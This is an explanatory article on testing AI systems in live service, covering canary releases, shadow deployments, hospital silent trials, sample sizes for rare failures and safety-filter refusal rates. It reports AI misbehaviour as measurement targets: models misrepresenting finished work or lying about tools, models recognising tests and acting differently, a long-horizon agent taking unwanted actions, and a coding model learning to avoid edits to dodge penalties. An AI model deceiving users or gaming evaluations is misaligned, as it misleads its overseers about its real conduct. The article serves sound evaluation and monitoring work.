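# Evaluating AI systems in live service without spoiling the test or the service

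## Why AI systems are tested in service, and what can go wrong

Live evaluation means measuring an AI system while it serves real users, on their traffic or on the machines that serve them. Offline evaluation means running a model on a fixed set of inputs away from users. Companies that operate chatbots and coding assistants do both, usually offline first. Offline tests are cheap and repeatable, and they harm nobody if the model does something terrible. Live tests give up most of these advantages, but they are justified because the inputs, load and surrounding software of a real service all differ from the laboratory's.

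The inputs a model receives in an app can change its answers substantially. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Google Gemini users pasted prepared questions into their own accounts. The same questions were also put to the same underlying models directly, through the programming interface (API). Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' own sessions. The models are now old and both apps have changed, so the sizes of these differences will not carry over. The paper attributes the gap to personalisation, meaning the memory and history that an app feeds to the model. Chat apps also add standing instructions that a bare API call lacks, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The distinction hardly matters to a tester,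 because in either case the API result described a setup that no user of the app was using.

Users also change their prompts once they start using a new model. A comparison on fixed prompts misses this, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that such a comparison cannot by itself predict the result of a live experiment.

Load is even harder to imitate. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (in universal time). Prompts ran from about a hundred tokens to a hundred thousand, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Over the year, inputs grew longer and outputs grew shorter. A benchmark that sends similar prompts at a steady pace reproduces none of this. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, according to *Canarying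 Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large services.

A better offline score does not reliably mean a better product. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) compared offline gains with live gains across 183 past experiments from the archive of the website Upworthy. The two were only weakly related, although both were measured precisely, and the paper's decision rule would have sent all 183 changes to a live test. The experiments tested headlines, so the result is little evidence about chatbots in particular. But a team can make the same comparison to check whether its own offline tests can be trusted, which few teams seem to do.

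### The path of a request

Suppose someone types a question into a chat app. The app adds a system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's words), the conversation so far, and perhaps notes from memory. It sends all of this to a gateway, which picks a server.

The servers that run a model may be very different from one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* also mentions a separate pool of servers for very long conversations. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means that once a server has answered a user, that user's follow-up questions will probably go to the same server. A faulty server can therefore give one user bad answers repeatedly while another user gets none.

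Stickiness lets a server reuse work it has already done. Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. If an earlier request began with the same text, the server can reuse those results, a technique called prefix caching. The reuse works only from the start of the text, so one changed word near the top forces the server to recompute everything after it. In *Lodestar* (2026), the gateway splits the prompt into tokens, works out what share of them each server already holds, chooses a server, sends the request and updates the index. Nixon and colleagues found that load balancing, which spreads requests evenly to keep the machines busy, reduces the savings because it scatters related requests. Caching also affects testing, because the stored results belong to one set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A new model therefore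 starts with an empty cache and can look slower than it will be a day later.

On the server, the request joins a batch of requests that the machine processes together. Traffic at that moment determines which other users' requests share the batch, and the batch's size can slightly change the arithmetic and sometimes the answer. The model reads the prompt, then writes its reply one token at a time. For each token, it computes probabilities, and the software draws at random from the most likely candidates. At Anthropic, these are typically the tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. The same prompt can therefore produce a good reply and, a minute later, a poor one, even when nothing is broken.

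Many services also run safety filters, which are smaller models or rules that check the prompt, the reply or both, and may block an answer before the user sees it. An offline test of the model's weights alone skips nearly all of these steps.

### The model as a configuration

What a user calls "the model" is a configuration made up of the weights, system prompt, settings, surrounding software, serving software and hardware. The same is true of agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone evaluating an agent is evaluating the model and the software around it together.

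An AI system's weights change less often than the software and settings around them. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed three things in its coding assistant, Claude Code: the default amount of reasoning before an answer, the handling of old reasoning in idle sessions, and a line of the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change made the assistant worse for some users, and none involved new weights. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record an extension of Claude's memory on 25 August, one week before the company launched new models. A comparison of late August with early September would therefore combine the effects of at least two changes.

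Outsiders also have difficulty testing the configuration used in a chat app. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the system prompt of its chat apps, uses different versions in different chats, and publishes only some of them. The updates do not apply to the API, so a researcher who tests Claude through the API is testing a different configuration from the one in the app.

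*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much a model's behaviour changes while it is in service. The paper tracked rates of misbehaviour across several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The median variation in these rates was larger within one model's time in service than between one model and its successor, but in the categories with the largest swings, the variation between models was larger. OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments during the same weeks, so these data don't show what caused the changes. Still, a misbehaviour rate reported with a model's name but no date or configuration is hard to interpret.

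### Five ways to test

In an offline evaluation, a team gives the model a fixed set of inputs, and a grader (a rule or another model) labels the outputs. The team can repeat the test after every change to the software.

In a shadow deployment, the service sends a copy of live requests to the new model but shows users only the old model's replies. The team may discard the new model's answers or keep them to study.

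A canary is a small part of the service that receives a change first, for a limited time. The team compares it with the rest of the service, the control group, and withdraws the change if the canary does worse.

An A/B test randomly assigns users or requests to two versions and compares the results. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". That is a fair description of the logic, but teams use a canary mainly to catch breakage and an A/B test usually to find out which version works better for users.

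In replay, the team takes a recorded conversation, removes an old reply and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how an unreleased model will behave.

| Method | Who sees the new model's answers | Extra computing | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Only the testers | One or more runs per test item, on any machine | Faults on inputs that nobody thought to include; effects of live load |
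| Shadow deployment | Only the testers, if they keep the answers | One more answer per copied request, for each candidate | How users would have responded |
| Canary | A small share of users | Little, since each request still gets one answer | Harms that are rare or slow to appear |
| A/B test | Everyone assigned to the new version | Little, for the same reason | Why a result changed; harms outside the chosen measures |
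| Replay | Only the testers | One new reply per sampled conversation, at any hour | How users adapt to the new model; very rare behaviour |

The computing a test needs matters more for language models than for ordinary websites, because the chips are expensive and often fully occupied. *Shadow experiments*, a manual from the model-hosting company Together AI, warns that each added candidate multiplies the copied traffic. If two candidates each receive copies of a tenth of the requests, the operator has a fifth more requests to process. The operator learns how the new version copes with real traffic. *Shadow tests*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the method for changes of software container or machine type as well as for new models. Whatever the method, AWS's *Continuous deployment* calls for a way to return to the previous model or switch to a simple substitute.

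### How the test and the service corrupt each other

A live test can fail because the service distorts the measurement. This can happen when one group's servers are busier than the other's, or when both groups depend on the same machinery. Google warns that in the second case a bad canary may also harm the control group, which makes the two groups look alike and the fault look smaller than it is.

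Selection bias is harder to notice. The GPT-5 rates above come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and they exclude business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Schultzberg describes a subtler form, which arises when a team releases changes based on offline results alone and so no longer learns how those changes do with users. If the offline test stops predicting live results, the team can't tell from the remaining data. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of the approved changes to a live experiment anyway.

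Unlike a web page, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which distorts the results. In OpenAI's work, a GPT-5.2 model classified conventional tests as tests almost every time, and wrongly classified real traffic as a test in about one case in twenty.

Testing can also harm the service. Test requests can slow down users' requests when they share the same chips. A canary exposes some people to any faults in the new version, and limits the harm only by keeping their number small. The worst case is a test with real side effects. A discarded chat reply does no harm, but an agent working on a copied request could send an email or delete a file before its output is discarded. Williams and colleagues note that an unreleased model with access to live systems could, during the evaluation, cause the harms the evaluation is meant to predict. They had another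 language model imitate the tools' responses instead.

Reducing the risk to either the service or the test often increases the risk to the other. A test run at four in the morning disrupts fewer users but misses faults that appear only under heavy traffic. A smaller canary release puts fewer people at risk but yields fewer observations.

### What an alignment evaluation counts

An alignment evaluation measures whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, rather than how capable it is. Typical targets are deception (reporting a search that the model never ran), flattery (agreeing with a user against the evidence) and overstepping instructions (deleting files when the user asked for a list of them). These failures are harder to count than server errors, which the software logs. A person or another model has to read a reply to judge whether it is deceptive, and often has to read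 the model's written reasoning too.

The behaviour is also rare. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues' graders found GPT-5.4 misrepresenting finished work in 259 of every 100,000 replies and lying about its tools in 207. False claims to be working in the background came to about 8. Now suppose that a team wants to notice when such a rate rises by half. With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm, an 80% chance of catching a real rise), each group needs roughly

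n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

replies, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. For a server error that strikes 2% of requests, n is about 3,800. It is about 38,000 for lies about tools and 940,000 for the claims of background work. A canary that would expose a crash within minutes may never gather enough replies for these, even if a grader reads every one.

When a behaviour is rare, a grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a fault's true rate halves from 10 to 5 per 100,000 replies, but the grader also wrongly flags 20 replies per 100,000 from the old model and 40 from the new one because its style is different. The measured rate rises from 30 to 45, and the team concludes that the new model is worse. Schultzberg shows that a grader equally accurate on both versions changes only the size of the measured difference, not its direction. Unequal accuracy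 can reverse the direction, and more test items make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its replay method can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing one. Teams look for such failures by writing prompts designed to provoke them. This can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little idea of how often users will encounter it.

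## Google's partial rollouts: comparing a small canary with the rest of the service

Most incidents on Google's services start when its engineers release new software or settings. A canary limits the damage from a bad change by releasing it to a small part of the service first. The engineers choose how much of the service will receive the change, and for how long. The canary has to be large and long enough to receive the range of requests that users send, so a service with varied requests needs more traffic in its canary than one with similar requests. The release schedule limits how long a canary can last. For example, a team that releases daily and runs one canary at a time can't let each one last a week.

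A load balancer then sends a small share of requests to servers running the new version, while the other servers keep running the old one. Monitoring software records failures, delays and other metrics for each group. If the canary's metrics stay close to the control group's, the team gives the change a larger share of traffic and compares again. If they diverge, the rollout software pauses the rollout, restores the old version or alerts an engineer. Google prefers to judge the first and smallest stage by unmistakable signs, such as crashes and failed requests, and to leave subtler metrics for the larger stages.

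In Google's worked example, a release fails 20% of the requests it receives. If a canary sends only 5% of traffic to that release, the failures come to 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1% of all requests. If the service has a target of 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, a full release would use up the month's permitted failures in 3.6 hours, while the canary would take three days.

The fault is also hard to spot in a chart of errors across the whole service, because the total rises by only one percentage point, which could have many causes. Plotting the two versions separately shows an error rate of 20% for the canary and nearly zero for the rest of the service. For an AI service, each line on the chart has to represent one complete configuration, including the system prompt.

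This calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of failed requests. Google acknowledges in a footnote that it leaves out incidents such as data leaks, in which one failure can be enough to cause the harm. An agent deleting a customer's files is more like a data leak than a failed request.

### How the comparison goes wrong

Google advises against replacing every server at once, without a canary, and comparing the service before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, the team would be comparing a working day with a weekend. A completely broken release would also hit every user until someone reversed it. Most public complaints that a chatbot has "got worse" rest on the same before-and-after comparison, so other changes over time can distort them too.

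Side-by-side comparison removes that problem, but other timing problems remain. A canary should run at a busy enough hour, and its metrics should be averaged over a period no longer than the canary itself. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, the metric includes the half hour before it started, so an unrelated burst of errors in that time can make a healthy release look bad. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, since the effects of overlapping canaries can mix.

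In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley draw on experience at Google and the navigation app Waze. They recommend against comparing the canary with long-running production servers, because those servers have full caches and the canary's do not. They suggest instead starting a fresh set of servers with the old version, equal to the canary in number, starting time and traffic.

Davidovich and Chamley also suggest two ways to check the comparison itself. The first is an A-A test, in which the "canary" is the same version as the control, so the analysis should find no difference. The second is to test a deliberately broken version, which the analysis should reject. A team that measures deception or flattery could run both checks on its grader, with little effort, before trusting it to judge a new model.

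Contamination between the groups is harder to remove. Google describes a user whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control group. The canary's reply may change what the user asks next, which would affect the control group's behaviour. In a chat app this would happen all the time, because the old model would be continuing a conversation that the new model had partly written. The obvious remedy is to keep each conversation, or each user, on one version. Google gives similar advice for systems that process long jobs in stages. Each job should stay with one group, and the canary should last at least as long as a single job. For an agent that works on a task for three days, the canary should therefore run for at least three days.

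The comparison also fails when a canary's fault spreads to the control group through a system they share. Suppose the new version overloads a shared database and errors rise from 0.1% to 4% in both groups. The comparison shows no difference, so the canary passes. A fixed limit, say 1% errors for any part of the service, would stop the release, though it wouldn't identify the cause. Google therefore recommends using absolute measures, such as the service's published targets, alongside the comparison.

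### Google's automated judge

Few engineers want to do this analysis by hand for every release, so Google built a central service to do it. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the service, called CAS, which was then evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The rollout software installs a change on some servers and sends CAS a list of the canary servers, a list of control servers and a period to compare. For each metric, CAS fetches the two sets of measurements and applies a statistical test that returns PASS or FAIL, and a single FAIL fails the whole release. CAS needs at least five minutes of data, and it returns NONE if it cannot determine a result.

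CAS deliberately gives no probability or confidence score. With a score, every rollout tool would need its own rule for acting on it, and the developers wanted that decision made in one place.

Rejecting a release whenever it fails any one check produces many false alarms. If a release faces twelve independent checks, and each wrongly fails a healthy release 5% of the time, 46% of healthy releases will fail at least one. CAS reduces the problem by recording how each program did on each test in past releases and disregarding a failure when the program usually fails that test. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if an engineer keeps retrying a bad release, CAS will eventually treat the bad behaviour as normal. The same method would be a poor way to judge alignment, because if every release of a model flattered its users, flattery would become part of the baseline.

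When CAS sets its own tests, it also makes only relative comparisons, such as whether a metric rose by more than 5%. Such a test misses slow decline, because twenty releases that each raise an error rate by 5% multiply it by 2.65. It also works very badly for a metric that is usually zero, because a single event is then an infinite increase. Davidovič and Beyer say that this limitation had little practical impact at Google. It would matter more for misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies.

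Google's systems export vast numbers of metrics, but CAS worked best with a few that stay steady when a service is healthy and change drastically when it is not. Such metrics were surprisingly rare. Some users distrusted the verdicts and released broken software after a FAIL, so the developers added explanations in plain language.

The team also had difficulty showing that CAS was worth having, because nobody can measure an outage that did not happen. Instead, they looked at large outages that CAS could have prevented but didn't, then usually built the missing feature. Davidovič and Beyer believe that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report that such outages are visibly more common among groups that do not use it. Those groups may differ in other ways, so I would put more weight on the claim that CAS prevents outages than on the estimate of hundreds. Davidovich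 and Chamley report Waze's estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

A gradual rollout can also miss a fault completely. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the software that checks customers' requests against their quotas. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code went out region by region without trouble because nothing triggered the faulty part. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields triggered it. Unlike the code, that change reached every region within seconds, and it crashed the software in all of them. The disruption lasted about seven hours and affected OpenAI and Shopify among others, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. A language model that misbehaves only with a particular tool could likewise pass a canary if the tool were added two weeks later.

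### How many replies a rare failure takes

If the grader finds no deception in a canary's replies, the team can still estimate an upper limit on the true rate. If the rate is p and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing no deception in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 replies with no deception found.

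Even a good model may fail that test. If its true rate is one in a million, the 300,000 replies still have a 26% chance of including at least one case. With one case, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team has to collect more replies.

Detecting a change takes more replies than setting a limit. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the new version doubles that to 20. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise, the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives about 235,000 replies for each group. At low rates, the number needed in each group to detect a doubling is roughly 23.5/p, where p is the old rate.

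| Old rate per 100,000 replies | Replies with no case that put the rate below this | Replies per group to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 2,350,000 |

Monitoring ordinary product metrics takes far fewer users. Uber, the ride-hailing company, calculated that a total of about 18,000 users across both groups was enough to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% worsening in a metric that averages about 0.8.

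The groups in the table are equal in size, but with a 5% canary, the control group is nineteen times larger than the canary. This helps a little, because detecting the rise from 10 to 20 then takes about 161,000 canary replies instead of 235,000. But the whole service must handle 3.2 million replies in the meantime, compared with 470,000 for an even split. At a million replies a day, that takes a little over three days. If the new version is worse, some users receive its bad replies throughout that time, though far fewer users than under an even split.

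All these figures assume independent replies, but replies to the same person are not independent. Someone who asks an assistant to run tests it cannot run may get several false reports in one afternoon. When Uber automated its rollouts, a test that treated sessions as independent raised false alarms just over 30% of the time, because sessions from the same user resembled one another. A corrected test brought this down to 5%, even with continuous monitoring. If each user contributes ten replies, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the team needs 1.9 times as many replies as it would if they were independent. Keeping each user on one version protects the groups from contamination, but it also means the team has to count users as well as replies.

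Grader errors further increase the number of replies needed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, on medical treatments, warns that zero recorded events do not prove a treatment harmless, and asks how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. When a grader finds no cases in n replies, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/n if it catches every real case, but 6/n if it catches only half. False alarms are as troublesome. If the grader wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 replies from each version, true rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000 are measured as about 60 and 70. A doubling then looks like a rise of one sixth, and the team needs about a million replies per group. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe the same effect in drug trials, where random diagnostic errors tend to make a real difference look smaller.

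A small canary can still measure the more common kinds of misbehaviour. Detecting a doubling of GPT-5.4's lies about its tools would take about 11,000 replies per group, while detecting a doubling of its false claims of background work would take nearly 300,000. A team could reasonably make the check for lies about tools a condition of release and leave false claims of background work to longer monitoring or to tests on recorded conversations.

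### Staged releases of AI models

AI companies do release models in stages, but their published accounts contain little of this arithmetic. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, in which early builds of a chatbot model received a growing share of live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the previous one. The account of the rollout gives no rate for any kind of misbehaviour, although xAI separately reports fewer factual errors on a sample of real questions. Because the rollout involved several builds, the preference figure may not describe the model that xAI released.

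Other companies choose the first users instead of drawing them at random. Under GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, a new coding model goes to all staff, often after a trial within the team responsible, and then to customers, preferably by percentage. Anthropic gives a small group of customers a new model days before launch, and its *Behind the model launch* (2026) reports that their assessments affect the version the company ships. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited a new model to customers whom the US government had cleared. Staff, large customers and cleared organisations probably use a model differently from the general public. Their reports can reveal faults, but a low fault rate among them is weak evidence of a low rate among everyone else.

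Frequent updates make it harder to collect enough graded replies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new set of weights every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each version must first pass offline tests. To collect 300,000 graded replies before the next version arrives, Cursor would need 1,000 a minute. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if the model's behaviour has not changed much, which is what the test is meant to find out.

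In one case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its training penalised bad code but did not penalise writing no code. The share of replies with edits fell, and Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring. Comparing each version with the previous one might have shown only a small drop each time. For a model that changes this often, I think an absolute limit on such a rate, or a comparison with a version from some months earlier, matters more than the canary comparison.

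Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes automatic limits of this kind for conventional prediction models. New versions start with a small share of traffic, and the system restores the old version if errors, delays or processor use cross a threshold. Uber's engineers add that generative AI will also need measures of behaviour, such as policy compliance and the rate of invented facts. These will often need more traffic than the first stage of a rollout provides.

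The best recent evidence for starting small comes from a rollout with no control group. OpenAI gave its own staff limited access to a model that works on tasks for long periods, and monitored its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, changed the training and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then restored limited access. A single clear case was enough to justify the pause, and a sample-size calculation would not have improved the decision. The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of them in the weeks since, but it does not say how many tasks the model ran, so outsiders cannot estimate an upper limit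 on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of tasks.

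## Shadow deployment: hospital silent trials and other tests whose answers nobody sees

A shadow deployment sends copies of users' requests to the new model but shows users only the old model's answers. This keeps the new model's mistakes from reaching users, whereas even a small canary exposes some of them. Software logs both models' answers to each copied request, and the team compares them.

Because both models answer the same requests, a shadow test can need less data than a canary. A request on which both models fail, or both succeed, gives no evidence about which is better, so only the disagreements count. With the usual conventions, the number of copied requests needed to detect a change is roughly

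n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates and p₁₂ is the share of requests on which both models fail. Take a failure that rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies. If the new model fails wherever the old one did, and on as many requests again, the team needs about 78,000 copied requests. If the two models fail on entirely different requests, it needs 235,000, as many as in each group of an evenly split canary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so most real cases will probably fall somewhere between.

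Because of the same randomness, two different answers don't by themselves show that anything has changed. A team can measure the ordinary variation by sending some of the copied requests to a second instance of the old model. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk from Microsoft, Burns (2025) says that a new model or prompt rarely gives a clear "working" or "broken" signal, since it may improve some responses and worsen others.

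### Where to make the copy

The simplest place to copy a request is in the application's own code, which calls both models, saves both answers and returns only the old model's. If the code waits for the new model before replying, users have to wait too. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), a guide for engineers, therefore recommends handing the copy to a background process or a queue. With a queue, users aren't delayed if the new model is slow or crashes. But the new model can then process requests late, so the team no longer learns whether it could keep up with the afternoon peak.

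Alternatively, a proxy or load balancer can copy the traffic before it reaches the application, with no change to the application's code. Istio, a widely used program for managing traffic between services, has this feature built in and doesn't make the live reply wait for the copy. However, everything a request triggers may then happen twice. A third option is for the user's phone app to send each request to both models. This is the hardest version to stop, because switching it off may require a new release of the app.

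Uber runs thousands of prediction models, retrains many of them daily or weekly, and has built shadow testing into the software that serves them. According to Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021), a shadow test usually lasts days or weeks. The old and new models mostly need the same input data, so the server fetches it once for both. The server can also copy only the requests whose results it was going to log anyway, and pause the shadow models when the service is under heavy load.

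By October 2025, Uber was using shadow tests in more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. Some teams write their own checks. For others, the test runs automatically and mainly looks for drift, a shift in the new model's predictions. Drift shows that the two models' predictions differ, but not which are right. Teams also get full credit in Uber's scoring system for experiments they run themselves to measure business results such as conversion rates. Those experiments can hardly work unless customers see the new model's output. Uber does not say how many faults shadow testing has caught.

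Many teams copy only a sample of traffic. The anti-fraud team at the delivery company DoorDash starts with 1%. A sample that small takes little compute, but on a service with a million requests a day it yields only 10,000 answers daily. At that rate, it would take a month to collect the 300,000 failure-free answers needed to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000.

### A silent trial of kidney scans

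Hospitals also use this method, which they call a silent trial. A model processes real patients' data as it arrives, and the clinicians treating those patients do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto.

The model was meant to predict from an ultrasound which kidneys would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney in infants whose urine drains poorly. In some children the swelling resolves by itself. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve catheters and radiation. The developers trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested it on a random fifth of that collection.

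From August to December 2020, clinicians treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit. The researchers later recorded which children had surgery. The table gives results for the image-only version of the model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

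| Test | AUROC | Kidneys needing surgery that the model flagged | Other kidneys that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| The same scans after the repair | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial, 711 scans | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney. The patients were younger than those in the original dataset (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61) and had more right-sided obstructions, and the researchers suspected that these differences were the cause. They gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, and the AUROC rose to 0.51.

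The main cause was that the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved each new image as a JPEG before the model read it, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without any new training data. The offline test could not have revealed the problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images. A chat service could have a similar problem if it formats prompts differently in production and in its tests.

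The researchers then needed a second trial because they had used the first trial's scans to find the repair and then added them to the training data. Those scans could no longer serve as an independent test, so the second trial is better evidence that the repair worked.

Despite the AUROC of 0.92, roughly four out of five of the model's flags in the second trial were false alarms. Of the 711 scans, 75 showed kidneys that needed surgery, and the model flagged about 74 of these and about 305 of the others. The developers had set a low threshold because a missed case is worse than an unnecessary check, but false alarms matter for a tool meant to spare children invasive tests. Kwong and colleagues also checked a version of the model by subgroup and report that it caught every case among girls. There were only six such scans, so the result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. Repeat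 scans of the same child weaken the evidence further.

Hiding the output protected the measurement as well as the patients. If surgeons had seen a high score, they might have operated because of it, and the operation would have counted as proof that the model was right. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites research in which such feedback made successful models appear to get worse.

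### Other silent trials

Later trials have found smaller declines. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. The decline came partly from changes in the hospital's records. The model's most useful input was the recorded reason for the appointment. The share of appointments with no recorded reason fell from about 14% in most of the training years to 5 or 6% by the time the hospital acted on the predictions.

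Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system of language-model agents that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On old notes, the system scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects. In three months of silent use on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current events. The second score also covers judgements of cause and certainty, so it is hard to tell how much detection alone declined. Computing cost about two cents a note on the old notes, which suggests that it is a minor obstacle to a trial of this size.

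El Arab and colleagues found that models that performed well on old data frequently did worse in later tests, although one hospital's model stayed stable when researchers monitored it with its output hidden. Their review found only 18 studies of any kind on clinical AI after development, and few of those were silent trials. Hospitals also lack agreed rules for running silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a separate review, which found that some silent trials used measures with no clinical value and others reported little about how the model performed in the clinic. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both that review and the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The evidence supports at least some testing on live data, since offline tests did not reveal the Toronto model's complete failure.

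A silent trial cannot show whether a tool helps anyone. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it cannot directly show that the tool reduces pathologists' workload, because the pathologists never use the output. To test for a benefit, Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate randomised study with 17 research staff, in which the median time to review a note fell from about seven minutes to four.

### False refusals by Anthropic's safety filters

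Shadow testing suits safety filters particularly well because a filter only has to label conversations already taking place. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check exchanges with Claude for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and block the reply if they find it. They can also block harmless questions, and a test set written by the developers is a poor guide to how often this will happen to real users.

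For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of the filter in shadow on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have refused in live use. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on false refusals, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

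Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that comparison is weak. The older figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations with an earlier Claude model. That is 19 extra refusals, so chance alone could shift the rate by almost half in either direction. It is also a share of conversations, while the new figure is a share of queries. A closer comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production queries, making the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed far more compute.

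The reduction in computing is much larger. The new system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed. A first stage that needs very little computing reuses calculations Claude already made while writing its reply, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a separate model. In the shadow test, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. That share depends on what people ask, so it makes sense to measure it on real traffic. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original filters on a different model.

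### What a copied request can still do

A copied request can still affect users even though they never see the new model's answers. According to the guide to shadow mode, careless copying can collect a payment twice, send two emails or create the same customer twice. It can also double the bill for any outside data service that charges by the call. Engineers deal with this by marking each copy as a shadow request and returning a simulated response wherever it would trigger a real action. Every system that later handles the copy has to act on the marker, because a single payment service that ignores it can charge a customer twice.

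Agents are harder to shadow because each step depends on the result of the one before. The new agent can be given read-only access to real data, but the old agent may already have changed that data. Suppose a user asks for a duplicate order to be cancelled. The old agent cancels it, and a second later the new agent looks, finds no duplicate and reports that there is nothing to do. A grader comparing the two logs would probably mark the new agent down for a correct answer. Simulated tools avoid this problem, but they give the agent invented results to work from.

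Shared infrastructure can also make the new model look better than it is. Google gives the example of a cache used by both versions. The live request loads a document into the cache, so the copied request doesn't have to fetch it, and the new version looks faster than it will be when it has to fetch documents itself. Uber fetches input data once for both models, which saves money but hides the same delay.

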